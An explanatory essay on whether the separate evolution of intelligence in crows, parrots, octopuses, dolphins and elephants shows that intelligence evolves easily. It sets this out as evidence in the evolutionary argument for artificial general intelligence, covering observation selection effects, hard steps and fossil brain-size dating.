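# Intelligence in birds, cephalopods and cetaceans as evidence on how easily intelligence evolves

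## The evolutionary argument for AI and its selection problem

Crows, parrots and dolphins solve unfamiliar problems, learn quickly and remember well, at roughly the level of the great apes. Many authors include octopuses too, though others disagree. Because the lineages of these animals split from the human lineage between about 80 million and 600 million years ago, they provide evidence about how easily evolution produces intelligence, which we cannot learn from human history alone.

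How easily intelligence evolves is a question for biology, but much of the writing on it comes from people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly everything a human mind can do. They argue that if intelligence arises readily on planets with life, finding a workable design for it cannot be hopeless, and the history of life gives engineers a rough upper limit on the difficulty. That limit would not hold if humans are the result of a freak accident.

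### From evolution to engineering

Moravec (1976) set out an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He held that anything natural selection has built cannot be impossibly difficult for people to design. He drew a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes people had far surpassed the animals. He also supported his argument with non-human cases of intelligence, noting that it had evolved separately in molluscs and vertebrates.

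Moravec attributed AI's limits to a lack of computing power. He estimated that the machines of his day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as vision. A 1976 reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, objected that the field's existing ideas might fall short of human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Even if evolution shows that a solution exists, researchers may still be far from finding it.

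The philosopher David Chalmers later condensed the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, humans can probably produce AI within centuries. Evolution works without prior intelligence or forethought, so designers who can think ahead should be able to do the same job much faster. Chalmers acknowledged that critics might object that evolution may have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or "an enormous amount of luck", but he still thought the argument made a prima facie case.

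That remark about luck turns out to matter a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spelled out the steps between evolution and engineering, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
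4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

They accept the first step and are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs some confidence in human ingenuity, which has to come from outside the argument. Too much confidence makes the argument unnecessary, because someone who expects programmers to solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need evidence from evolution. Shulman's slide talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives one reason for moderate confidence. Natural selection explores nearby improvements through random mutation, whereas people have theory, planning and foresight, and have achieved things that organisms never did, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. So a problem that evolution solved without needing much luck should be well within human reach, even if how much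 faster people are than evolution varies from one problem to another. A variant of the argument replaces human ingenuity with rerunning natural selection on computers, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

Both versions depend on the second step.

### What every civilization sees

The second step treats Earth as a typical planet with life, without justification. Human intelligence appeared here within about four billion years of evolution, but that doesn't show that evolution tends to produce it in that time, because only a planet that has produced intelligent observers has anyone on it to examine the record.

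Shulman and Bostrom sharpen the point with two hypotheses:

- **Non-hard Intelligence.** Simple ways of being intelligent are plentiful and easy to stumble on, so small improvements can lead step by step from the first primitive nervous systems to a brain like the human one. Most living planets end up with a species at the human level.
- **Hard Intelligence.** Designs that work are rare, and no such gradual path leads to them. Evolution gets there only by an extraordinary stroke of luck, on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ living planets.

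The second number is deliberately tiny. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so under Hard Intelligence nobody should expect to find another civilization in it. But if the whole universe has enough planets for intelligence to evolve somewhere, the beings on that planet would find, as humans do, that evolution produced them. The probability that an evolved civilization finds intelligence in its own ancestry is therefore 1 under both Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence. Since the likelihood ratio is 1, this observation should not change anyone's opinion about which hypothesis is true.

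This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places that produced observers get observed. Shulman's slides illustrate it by comparing intelligence with sonar, which is navigation by echoes. We can reasonably infer from the existence of bats that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, people would not expect to find it on their planet. The same inference about human intelligence is suspect, because intelligent creatures will always find intelligence on their own planet.

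The bias also applies to events long before the human brain evolved. Anything that observers needed in order to exist could have been a fluke without looking like one. Shulman and Bostrom's examples of things whose improbability might be hidden this way include nervous systems, complex cells, the origin of life and even the layout of the Solar System. The bias does not apply to animal abilities that observers did not need in order to exist, which is why the argument considers crows and octopuses.

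### Two rules for reasoning as an observer

Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, and how much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on the answer. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as someone picked at random from a reference class, meaning a chosen group of observers such as all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist.

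SIA nearly eliminates the selection problem. Non-hard Intelligence predicts 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should, on a first pass, come to think Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. No fossil or experiment could plausibly outweigh a factor that large. SIA therefore favours easy evolution almost before anyone has looked at the data, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion on such thin grounds.

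SSA has no such built-in preference. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our own origin is uninformative, as described above. The remaining evidence is the rest of the evolutionary record. Shulman and Bostrom show how this works with echolocation. Suppose someone is evenly split between the view that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers and the view that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth should make the second view 100 times as likely as the first. That is a meaningful update, though far smaller than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Not finding echolocation would have favored the first view.

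### Convergence and brain size

For clever animals, the most relevant part of the evolutionary record is convergent evolution, the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight independently, and their wings are built differently. A bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers, while a bird's is a feathered forelimb with the fingers mostly fused. Four separate origins make it hard to believe that flight required extraordinary luck, at least once there were animals whose bodies could support it. If intelligence also evolved several times, a similar argument might apply to it.

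Intelligence is harder to recognise than a wing, and behaviour leaves few fossils. Skulls do survive, and so researchers who want to know when a lineage became clever often fall back on brain size. Raw size misleads, because large animals tend to have large brains whatever they do with them; the sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal. Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects, since brains grow more slowly than bodies from one species to the next, and by that measure some mice come out level with humans. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an attempt to do better. It compares an animal's actual brain mass with the brain mass expected for an animal of its body size:

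EQ = actual brain mass ÷ expected brain mass

The expected brain mass comes from a curve fitted across many species. A widely used formula for mammals is 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. For a person weighing 65 kilograms, it gives an expected brain mass of about 194 grams. A brain of 1,350 grams therefore has an EQ of about 7, meaning it is about seven times as heavy as that of a typical mammal of the same size, which has an EQ of 1.

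A lineage can raise its EQ by shrinking its body while its brain stays the same size, without necessarily becoming more intelligent. A curve fitted to mammals may also mean little for birds, let alone octopuses, so EQ is most useful for comparing mammals with one another, or earlier and later members of one lineage.

### The tree and its dates

To count how many times intelligence arose, one first has to know how the animals are related. For any two lineages the important point on the tree is the last common ancestor, the most recent species from which both descend. The approximate dates are these:

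| Lineages | Split (million years ago) | Last common ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and octopuses | 560–600 | A tiny wormlike sea animal |
| Mammals and birds | 320 | An early land vertebrate |
| Primates and elephants | 100, perhaps 80 | An early placental mammal |
| Primates and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) | 90–95, perhaps under 80 | A slightly later placental mammal |
| Crows and parrots | 55–60 | An early land bird |

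The first four splits happened one after another along the line that leads to humans. The oldest separated our ancestors from those of octopuses and all other molluscs, as well as insects and earthworms. Shulman and Bostrom describe the last common ancestor before that split as having an extremely primitive nervous system. Next, the ancestors of birds split from the line leading to mammals. The ancestors of elephants later split from the line leading to primates, followed by those of whales and dolphins. The crow–parrot split, by contrast, happened within the birds. Humans are therefore much more closely related to dolphins than to crows, and much more closely related to crows than to octopuses.

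These dates come mostly from molecular clocks. Genetic differences between two lineages accumulate after they split, and researchers use fossils of known age to convert the amount of difference into years. The oldest secure fossil of a group sets a minimum age for it. Setting a maximum is harder because it requires finding rocks that should contain fossils of the group but don't.

The estimated date of the human–octopus split depends heavily on the choice of maximum age. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) based their maximum on the Weng'an fossils of China, which are about 587 million years old and very well preserved, but include no definite animals of the relevant kind. They placed the split between 574 and 553 million years ago. In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence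 estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) described fossils from Mongolia with much the same species and quality of preservation. These also include no definite animals, even though they date from between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals were certainly abundant. The lack of definite animals at Weng'an is therefore weak evidence that they had not yet evolved. Using older rocks for the maximum, Lole Durbin and colleagues dated the origin of bilaterians (the large group of animals, most of them two-sided, that contains both humans and octopuses) to about 667 to 692 million years ago, roughly 100 million years earlier than Carlisle and colleagues had. The human–octopus split came somewhat after that origin, so the conventional date of 560 to 600 million years ago could well be too recent.

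The dates for mammals, by contrast, may be too old. Shulman and Bostrom put the split between primates and elephants at about 100 million years ago. *Evolutionary analyses of polymeric immunoglobulin receptor (pIgR) in the mammals*, a study of an immune-system gene, used 99 million years for that split and 94 million for the one between primates and cetaceans, both taken from TimeTree, a public database of divergence dates. *The Making of Calibration Sausage Exemplified by Recalibrating the Transcriptomic Timetree* explains that an influential minimum age for placental mammals, 95.3 million years, assumed that certain Cretaceous animals were early placentals, but later anatomical work has consistently placed them outside the group. *On the origin of animals and placental mammals* (Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dates the primate–elephant split, the oldest among living placentals,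 to about 80 million years ago. A second model of how mutation rates vary gave 89 million but fitted the data far worse. If 80 million is right, primates and cetaceans split more recently than that.

Moravec dated the last common ancestor of humans and cetaceans to 30 million years ago, which is too recent by a factor of about three. The date for birds and mammals has changed much less. Moravec gave 300 million years, as did Shulman and Bostrom, and the current estimate is about 320 million. These revisions change how long each lineage had to evolve intelligence, but not the order in which the lineages branched. The newest work, if it holds up, adds roughly 100 million years to the separate evolution of octopuses and humans.

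## How animals outside the human line test the argument

Under the self-sampling assumption, intelligent animals on other evolutionary branches are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, but our own origin is not. Humans could have evolved even if crows had never become intelligent, so our existence did not guarantee that we would find intelligent crows.

Shulman and Bostrom turn this into a test. Observers must find that every innovation their intelligence required evolved at least once among their own ancestors. The selection effect does not require them to find that any of these innovations evolved twice, or in a non-ancestral lineage, meaning a branch of the tree of life that does not lead to them. If they do find a second case, they can treat it as evidence of how easily the innovation evolves, much as they would treat sonar in bats.

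The second case has to be a separate origin, meaning one evolutionary rise to advanced animal cognition (flexible problem solving, learning and memory at roughly great-ape level) from an ancestor that lacked it. A trait inherited from a shared ancestor doesn't count as a second case. Crows and people both have neurons, for example, because their common ancestor had them. Chimpanzzees don't count either, because their line split from ours only about 6 million years ago and they inherited most of their intelligence from ancestors we share.

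Biologists have proposed several lineages that would pass. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, cited growing evidence that intelligence evolved independently in several vertebrate groups besides primates, including dolphins, hyenas and the dog family. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) described research suggesting that birds and mammals evolved complex neural circuits separately. This section assumes for now that at least one of these independent origins is genuine.

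### The likelihoods

Let H be any hypothesis about how easily advanced cognition evolves, and assume that observers could not have evolved without it. Two probabilities matter:

- P(origin on the observers' own line | observers exist, H) = 1, whatever H is.
- P(origin on another line | observers exist, H) = q, where q is larger the more easily the trait evolves under H.

How strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another is measured by its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. For the origin of intelligence on our own line, this ratio is always 1, because observers will find intelligence in their own lineage however rarely it evolves. For an origin elsewhere, the ratio can be very large. If each lineage with a simple nervous system had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving intelligence in the time available, and a planet had a hundred such lineages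 besides the one that led to its observers, only about 1 in 10,000 planets with observers would have a second intelligent lineage. If the chance per lineage were 1 in 20, more than 99% of them would. Finding a second intelligent lineage on Earth therefore favours the higher chance by a factor of about 10,000.

The calculation works because the existence of observers guarantees good luck in one lineage but does not make it more likely in the other hundred. It would fail if the luck were in something all the lineages shared, such as the planet or an ancestor.

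Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, had already used repetition in this way. He was looking for the "Great Filter", one or more highly improbable steps that would explain why we see no alien civilizations, and he proposed that a good candidate should have happened only once. He ruled out flight, sight, photosynthesis and limbs because each had evolved several times on Earth. But a step that happened only once may still have been easy, for instance if the first species to take it prevented others from following.

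### An example of elimination

People can be unsure where in evolution the difficulty lies, as well as how great it is. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time exceeds the period for which a planet is habitable. Imagine someone who takes the wormlike last common ancestor of humans and octopuses as a reference point, and who divides their credence as follows:

- **40%:** evolution is easy, with no hard step anywhere.
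- **20%:** there is a hard step before the shared ancestor, perhaps in the origin of complex cells or of nervous systems.
- **20%:** there is a hard step between that ancestor and advanced animal cognition.
- **20%:** there is a hard step after advanced animal cognition, on the way to human level.

They start with a total credence of 60% that intelligence is hard to evolve. They then learn that advanced cognition also arose on a branch that split off at the shared ancestor. A hard step in the middle stretch would have made that almost impossible, so they drop that option. The other three options had 80% between them, so they divide each by 0.8 to bring the total back to 100%. Easy evolution rises to 50%, and the early and late hard steps rise to 25% each. Their total credence that intelligence is hard to evolve therefore falls to 50%.

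The drop is modest because clever animals fit the remaining options equally well. Clever animals on several branches are as likely with an early hard step as with easy evolution, since life on any planet with observers has already passed the early step. A late hard step wouldn't prevent crow-level intelligence from evolving either. The probability of a late hard step therefore rises, even though the evidence supports easy evolution overall.

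The size of the change depends on how much credence the person had placed in the middle. If *h* is their initial credence in hardness and *m* is the part of it that they assign to the middle, their new credence in hardness is (*h* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*). The table keeps *h* at 60% and moves credence between the three places:

| Early hard step | Middle hard step | Late hard step | Total hardness before | Total hardness after |
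|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 60% | 20% |

This evidence should matter a great deal to someone who thought the main obstacle to evolving intelligence was getting from worms to animals like crows, but it should barely change the view of someone who always suspected the obstacle was the origin of life.

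Ruling out a hard middle step entirely is also a simplification. Suppose a second clever lineage has a 10% chance of appearing if there is a hard step in the middle and a 90% chance under each of the other three options. With the original 40/20/20/20 split, finding such a lineage lowers credence in hardness from 60% to 51%, while finding none would have raised it to 85%. The evidence could easily have counted against easy evolution. Finding a clever lineage changes the credence only a little because three of the four options already made one likely.

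If octopuses count as intelligent, the middle stretch begins with the wormlike ancestor, but if only birds do, it begins roughly 250 million years later, with the last common ancestor of birds and mammals. The test could not then rule out a hard step between those two ancestors, because birds and mammals both inherited whatever it produced. So the dispute over how intelligent octopuses are matters to the argument, even though crows are the more convincing example.

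Bostrom redistributes probability in the same way when he looks for the Great Filter, except that he takes the empty sky as proof that a filter exists somewhere. Ruling out one location can therefore only make the others more likely, including those in our future. This is why he hoped Mars would be lifeless, and he thought the fossil of a complex animal there would be especially bad news because it would rule out a long stretch of the past at once. In the online discussion *Birds and mammals independently evolved intelligence*, one participant applies this reasoning to clever birds by imagining ten possible filters behind us and two ahead. If all twelve were equally likely, removing one from the past would raise the chance that the filter lies ahead from 17% to 18%. Shulman and Bostrom's question, by contrast, leaves open the possibility that there was no great difficulty at all, and in the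 worked example half of the credence removed from the middle option goes to easy evolution.

### From Moravec's confidence to a narrower conclusion

Moravec's original case for AI relied heavily on convergent evolution. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) begins with a natural history of intelligence, from octopuses through birds, whales and elephants to apes, before turning to computers. Moravec concluded that these "several examples" should give people "great confidence" of matching them "in short order".

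His confidence makes more sense given how highly he rated the animals. He believed that dolphins equalled people at many kinds of problem solving and perhaps at language, and that modern humans were probably not the most intelligent animals as individuals. The sceptical reply of the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, disagreed on that last point. If Moravec had been right, other lineages would have evolved nearly human-level intelligence independently, and the late hard step would have been ruled out, as the middle one was. In the worked example, credence in easy evolution would then rise to 67%. Shulman and Bostrom see no case of robustly human-level abilities evolving a second time, so they still consider the late hard step possible.

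They conclude more narrowly that convergence counts against great difficulty between the first primitive nervous systems and the fairly complex brains of crows, elephants and dolphins, provided that similar mechanisms underlie these animals' abilities and ours. They treat total credence in hardness as the sum of credences in each way intelligence could be hard to evolve, so ruling out some of those ways should lower the total. Convergence doesn't refute the general thesis that intelligence is exceedingly hard to evolve, which they consider consistent with the evidence under self-sampling. Taking convergence together with the timing of evolutionary events, they describe the support from self-sampling as mixed and "perhaps moderate".

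Shulman reaches a similar conclusion in his slides by treating Earth as a random draw from all planets with civilizations. He argues that animal intelligence then rules out a hard step much after the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, on the way to the abilities of crows and octopuses. Three possibilities remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and people, or the shared ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. In the third case, we find such a design in our past because planets without one rarely produce observers. This possibility is subtler than a hard step in the origin of neurons, because nervous systems might be common on planets with life while easily extended ones are rare, and the difference would not be apparent in an animal as simple as a worm.

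Shulman adds that the likelihood ratios are not extreme, so the answer depends on the credences people start with. The factor of 10,000 applies only when comparing easy evolution with a hard step in the middle. In the worked example, the odds of easy evolution against hardness in general rise only from 40:60 to 50:50, a factor of 1.5.

The evidence may be more useful to engineers than to biologists. Shulman points out that early hard steps seem less relevant to AI, because people who already have computers don't need to design multicellular life. If the early hard step in the example is of this kind, an engineer has to worry only about the middle and late ones, and the evidence lowers the chance that either exists from 40% to 25%. Shulman and Bostrom also consider the evidence from convergence quite significant for anyone who thinks that most of the innovations relevant to AI came after nervous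 systems. The evidence is less reassuring if the early luck was in the design of neurons or the first brains, which engineers may well have to match.

### Why self-indication leaves little to test

The animal evidence matters mainly to people who reject the self-indication assumption, because those who accept it already overwhelmingly favour easy evolution before considering any animals. Suppose, with the same 40/20/20/20 split, that each kind of hard step would make observers 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than easy evolution would. Weighting each option by the number of observers it implies then gives hardness a total probability of about 1.5 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Crow intelligence removes the middle option and reduces that total to about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a fall of one third that is too small in absolute terms to affect any decision.

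Self-indication is less decisive about moderate difficulty. It favours hypotheses on which many observers see what we see: a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and a sky with no sign of anyone else. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, fewer observers might find themselves in that position. Shulman and Bostrom also consider that advanced civilizations might run computer simulations containing vast numbers of observers. Once such civilizations are common enough to use most of the available resources, making intelligence still easier to evolve adds few observers. They conclude that self-indication allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Within that range, evidence from clever animals could still help someone choose between hypotheses.

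### The scalability caveat

The elimination example assumes that crows and octopuses have the same kind of intelligence as our ancestors had, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that they may not. Two brains can produce similar behaviour with different algorithms, and one of those algorithms may be much harder to build on. They compare the animals to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that programmers cannot easily adapt to other tasks. If a crow's brain is similarly hard to adapt, how easily it evolved is weak evidence of how hard human-level intelligence is to reach.

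The middle option in the example covers two possibilities. Either clever behaviour of any sort is hard to evolve, or only the extensible kind is. Clever crows count against the first possibility but not the second. If each started with 10% credence, total credence in hardness would fall only from 60% to 56%.

The caveat also makes it harder to choose which animals to use as evidence. Moravec was sure that birds had evolved their abilities independently because, as he understood the anatomy, they relied on forebrain regions that mammals lack. But when a clever animal's brain differs more from ours, we can be more confident that its intelligence evolved separately and less confident that it works in a way that could be extended to human level, and both effects are strongest for octopuses.

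How much to discount the evidence depends partly on how general the animals' abilities are. Shulman and Bostrom grant that octopuses and crows appear substantially general, unlike chess programs. An animal that copes with many unfamiliar problems is less likely to be relying on a narrow trick, though it could still be near the limit of what its kind of brain can do. No bird has reached human level, but this doesn't show that a bird's kind of brain couldn't, because birds face other obstacles. As Moravec noted, flight limits their size, and a brain that would work well if it were larger may be too heavy to carry.

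## When advanced cognition appeared in each lineage

If the last common ancestor of two lineages lacked an ability, either lineage could have evolved it at any time after they split. Flight in mammals, for example, evolved long after mammals and birds split about 320 million years ago, since the oldest known bats are only a little over 50 million years old. Octopus intelligence could likewise be much more recent than the split between octopuses and humans.

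The dates matter because an ability that took 500 million years to appear in a lineage was probably harder to evolve than one that appeared almost at once. A lineage that has been intelligent for a very long time without becoming more so is also evidence about how hard further gains are to evolve.

### Brain casts, clocks and living relatives

The most direct evidence comes from fossil skulls. The cavity that held the brain often survives, and its volume gives an estimate of brain size. Marino, McShea and Uhen (2004), in *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales*, used CT scans to measure this cavity in 66 fossil whale skulls. They multiplied its area in each thin slice by the slice's thickness, added up the results, and counted each cubic centimetre as one gram of brain.

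That last step can introduce a large error. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, compared brain mass with cavity volume in modern animals. The brain filled about three quarters of the cavity in goats and 79% in a beluga, but only a third in bowhead whales, where blood vessels, membranes and fluid took up the rest. Their correction, based on 26 mammal species, gives an estimated brain mass of about 770 grams for a cavity of 1,000 cubic centimetres.

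Calculating an EQ also requires a body mass, and few fossil whales have complete skeletons. Marino and colleagues estimated body mass from the width of the occipital condyles, the two knobs where the skull meets the neck. Others have used vertebrae or body length. For *Dorudon atrox*, a whale that lived about 39 million years ago, published estimates run from 1,023 to 2,240 kilograms. Using the lowest estimate instead of the highest raises the animal's EQ by nearly 70% for the same brain mass. The curve that gives the expected brain mass is also uncertain. A study of 1,400 living and extinct mammals found that the relationship between brain and body size had shifted over the past 150 million years (reported in Newswise, 2021).

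Where no fossil braincases exist, researchers work backwards from living species. If two species share an ability, the simplest assumption is that they inherited it from their last common ancestor, which a molecular clock can date. Errors in the clock carry over into the result, but the assumption of inheritance is the bigger worry because the two species may have evolved the ability separately, and how readily that happens is the question in dispute.

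Monkeys show how the method can fail. Capuchins in South America use tools, as do macaques and chimpanzees in the Old World. The two groups split more than 36 million years ago, so if they inherited tool use from a common ancestor, it is at least that old. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023), a review of when intelligence and related traits arose in different lineages, cites fossil braincases that point to a later date. Early members of both groups had an EQ of about 1, on a version of the measure that corrects for how closely species are related. This is comparable to the EQ of tarsiers, solitary primates that don't use tools. Species in both groups now exceed 3. Capuchins and spider monkeys reached this level separately, after the ancestor of living South American monkeys, which lived 21 to 27 million years ago. In the Old World, monkeys and apes evolved larger brains independently within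 the last 17 to 18 million years. Dating tool use only from its presence in both groups would therefore have given a date at least 9 million years too early.

### Whales, dolphins and elephants

Cetaceans have left a long series of fossil braincases. Mussini takes two EQ estimates from *The evolutionary history of cetacean brain and body size* (Montgomery, Geisler and colleagues, 2013): 0.465 for the last common ancestor of cetaceans and hippos, and about 1.38 for the ancestor of all living whales and dolphins, roughly 35 million years ago. Early whales in between stayed close to the lower figure. EQ rose again 15 to 20 million years ago at the base of the delphinoids, the group that contains dolphins, porpoises, belugas and narwhals. Dolphins now have EQs of about 4 to 5, higher than any non-human primate. Montgomery and colleagues point out that until recently toothed whales, rather than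 primates, had the largest brains for their size of any mammals.

The fossils that Marino and colleagues measured show the same two steps. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the average EQs are:

| Group | Age (million years) | Average EQ |
|---|---|---|
| Early whales | 37–47 | 0.46 |
| Early toothed whales | about 27 | 2.1 |
| Early delphinoids | about 14 | 3.5 |
| Living delphinoids | 0 | 3.3 |

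Both increases were statistically significant, but individual fossils vary widely. Four skulls of *Kentriodon*, an early delphinoid, give EQs from about 1.8 to 4.3. The first increase is also weaker evidence of greater intelligence than it appears, because most of it came from smaller bodies. Average body mass fell from 1,654 to 207 kilograms, while average brain mass rose only from 749 to 782 grams.

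Waugh and Thewissen dispute the date of the first rise. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated the weights of whales that lived more than 34 million years ago from vertebrae or body length, and those of later whales from the occipital condyles. This change of method could create the appearance of a sudden change in relative brain size at that boundary. When Waugh and Thewissen used the condyles for both periods, they found that relative brain size rose about 5 million years before the boundary, when an extinct family called the basilosaurids originated. They found no significant rise when toothed whales appeared. But they had only seven early specimens and compared three basilosaurid species with four early toothed whales, so they could easily have missed a real increase.

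The dispute has little effect on the second rise, since Waugh and Thewissen kept Marino's body masses for fossil delphinoids. That rise led to dolphins, so 15 to 20 million years ago is the best date for the origin of their kind of intelligence. If large toothed whales such as the sperm whale also have it, its origin may go back to the first rise, 35 to 39 million years ago. Marino and colleagues found that EQs spanned almost the full modern range by about 14 million years ago and that the delphinoid average has not risen significantly since. They also found no general tendency for brains to enlarge across the toothed-whale tree, where increases were only slightly more common than decreases.

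EQ rose more slowly in elephants. Their early relative *Moeritherium*, which lived about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of about 0.2. Brains and bodies then grew together until about 30 million years ago, when brains began to grow faster than bodies, in steps. The last common ancestor of elephants and mammoths, which lived about 8 million years ago, probably had an EQ similar to that of living elephants, roughly ten times that of *Moeritherium*. Elephant intelligence therefore probably originated between 30 and 8 million years ago.

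A dwarf elephant from Sicily shows why EQ alone can't establish how intelligent an extinct animal was. *Palaeoloxodon falconeri*, which lived about half a million years ago, had an EQ of around 4, on a par with dolphins. Mussini thinks it may have been unusually clever, and notes that it matured as slowly as humans do. But its ancestors had shrunk on an island, and its brain may have been large for its body only because an elephant's brain can't work if it is much smaller.

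### Crows and parrots

Bird brain sizes are well studied, although the cleverest groups have a poor fossil record. Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, analysed more than 2,000 species of living birds, 22 extinct birds and 12 dinosaurs from the group that gave rise to birds. They fitted lines relating brain size to body size and looked for branches of the evolutionary tree where the slope or height of the line changed.

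Early birds such as *Archaeopteryx*, about 150 million years old, had brains no larger relative to body size than those of closely related dinosaurs. The evolution of flight made no clear difference to relative brain size. Nine shifts in the relationship between brain and body size took place between 66 and 56 million years ago, after the mass extinction that killed the other dinosaurs, and many of them happened because bodies shrank. Ksepka and colleagues concluded that birds reached their greatest relative brain size much later, within about the last 23 million years, when the living groups of crows and parrots diversified.

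Crows and parrots evolved large brains relative to their body size in different ways. Parrots mainly became smaller, while corvids, the family of crows, ravens, magpies and jays, evolved both larger bodies and larger brains. The typical corvid has a body about 5.5 times as heavy as the songbird average and a brain about 4.5 times as large. Based on the usual songbird scaling, a body that heavy would have a brain only about three times the average size, so corvid brains are roughly 50% larger than their body size predicts. Relative brain size also evolved about 13 times as fast in corvids as in other songbirds.

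The oldest corvid fossils, *Miocorvus* and *Miocitta*, are about 15 million years old, which is roughly the age molecular clocks give for the family. They are mainly broken limb bones, so they provide no direct evidence about the birds' brains. Mussini suggests that these small birds may have been closer in ability to ordinary songbirds than to most living corvids. Corvid fossils of a modern type appear only within about the last 5 million years. Corvid intelligence could therefore be as old as the family or considerably younger.

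Mussini estimates the age of parrot intelligence by comparing living species. Keas, large parrots from New Zealand, belong to a branch that separated early from all other living parrots. Both keas and some cockatoos are good at solving puzzles. If they inherited this ability from their last common ancestor, parrot intelligence is 30 to 40 million years old. Ksepka and colleagues estimate that the largest parrot brains evolved at least 7 million years later. The two dates are compatible if the common ancestor was already fairly clever and some of its descendants became more so. Keas and cockatoos might instead have become clever separately, as capuchins and apes did, but there are too few fossil parrot skulls to tell.

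### Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

Cephalopods, the molluscs that include octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses, have no bony skull to preserve the shape of the brain, so all estimates of when they became intelligent are based on the anatomy of living species and on fossils of shells and bodies. These estimates differ by hundreds of millions of years.

Mussini attributes the oldest date to the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver, whose 2009 work implied that cephalopod intelligence is about as old as the split between cephalopods and vertebrates. If so, cephalopods have had many of the prerequisites for technology for most of the history of animals without developing it, which suggests that the final step to technology is very unlikely. Mussini replies that cephalopod intelligence evolved much later than the split.

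The nautilus still lives in an external shell, as the first cephalopods did, and its brain is a ring around the gullet with little internal structure. Comparison with other molluscs suggests that the first cephalopods, more than 485 million years ago, had similar brains. The complex brains of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish must therefore have evolved later, after their lineage split from that of the nautilus.

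One hypothesis is that losing the shell made quick learning and flexible behaviour more valuable to cephalopods, because it exposed them to predators and let them use complicated habitats on the sea floor. Fossils show that shells shrank or disappeared several times after about 360 million years ago as fishes spread, particularly between about 200 and 66 million years ago. Early octopuses seem to have swum in open water, so if life on the sea floor drove octopus intelligence, that intelligence probably developed after the last common ancestor of living octopuses, which existed late in the age of dinosaurs. Mussini believes that squid became clever separately and later still, when they returned from deep water to the shallows within the last 66 million years.

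Finally, Mussini compares the brains of living species. The vampire squid, a deep-sea animal more closely related to octopuses than to squid, has a relatively small, smooth brain, while several kinds of coastal octopus have brains with folded lobes. Deep-sea life may have simplified the vampire squid's brain, but squid and cuttlefish also have smooth brains, so Mussini considers smoothness the original condition. Folded brains would then have evolved within the octopuses, probably more than once.

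This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because cuttlefish have smooth brains and can still distinguish quantities and wait for better food. A smooth-brained ancestor could have been clever too. Mussini accepts that the last common ancestor of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish was well above the usual level for molluscs, though below modern octopuses. If that level counts as advanced animal cognition, cephalopod intelligence could be a few hundred million years old. The case for an origin within the last 100 million years is circumstantial, but the evidence still favours Mussini over Lineweaver, because the oldest date requires abilities in animals that probably lacked the brains to support them.

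### The search for earlier cases

If advanced cognition had arisen repeatedly in earlier periods and then died out, looking only at living animals would make it seem more recent than it is. Mussini looked for such cases while examining the "Silurian hypothesis", the proposal that another species might have built a civilization on Earth before humans did. He was interested in any extinct animal that had even begun to combine intelligence with the other things technology requires.

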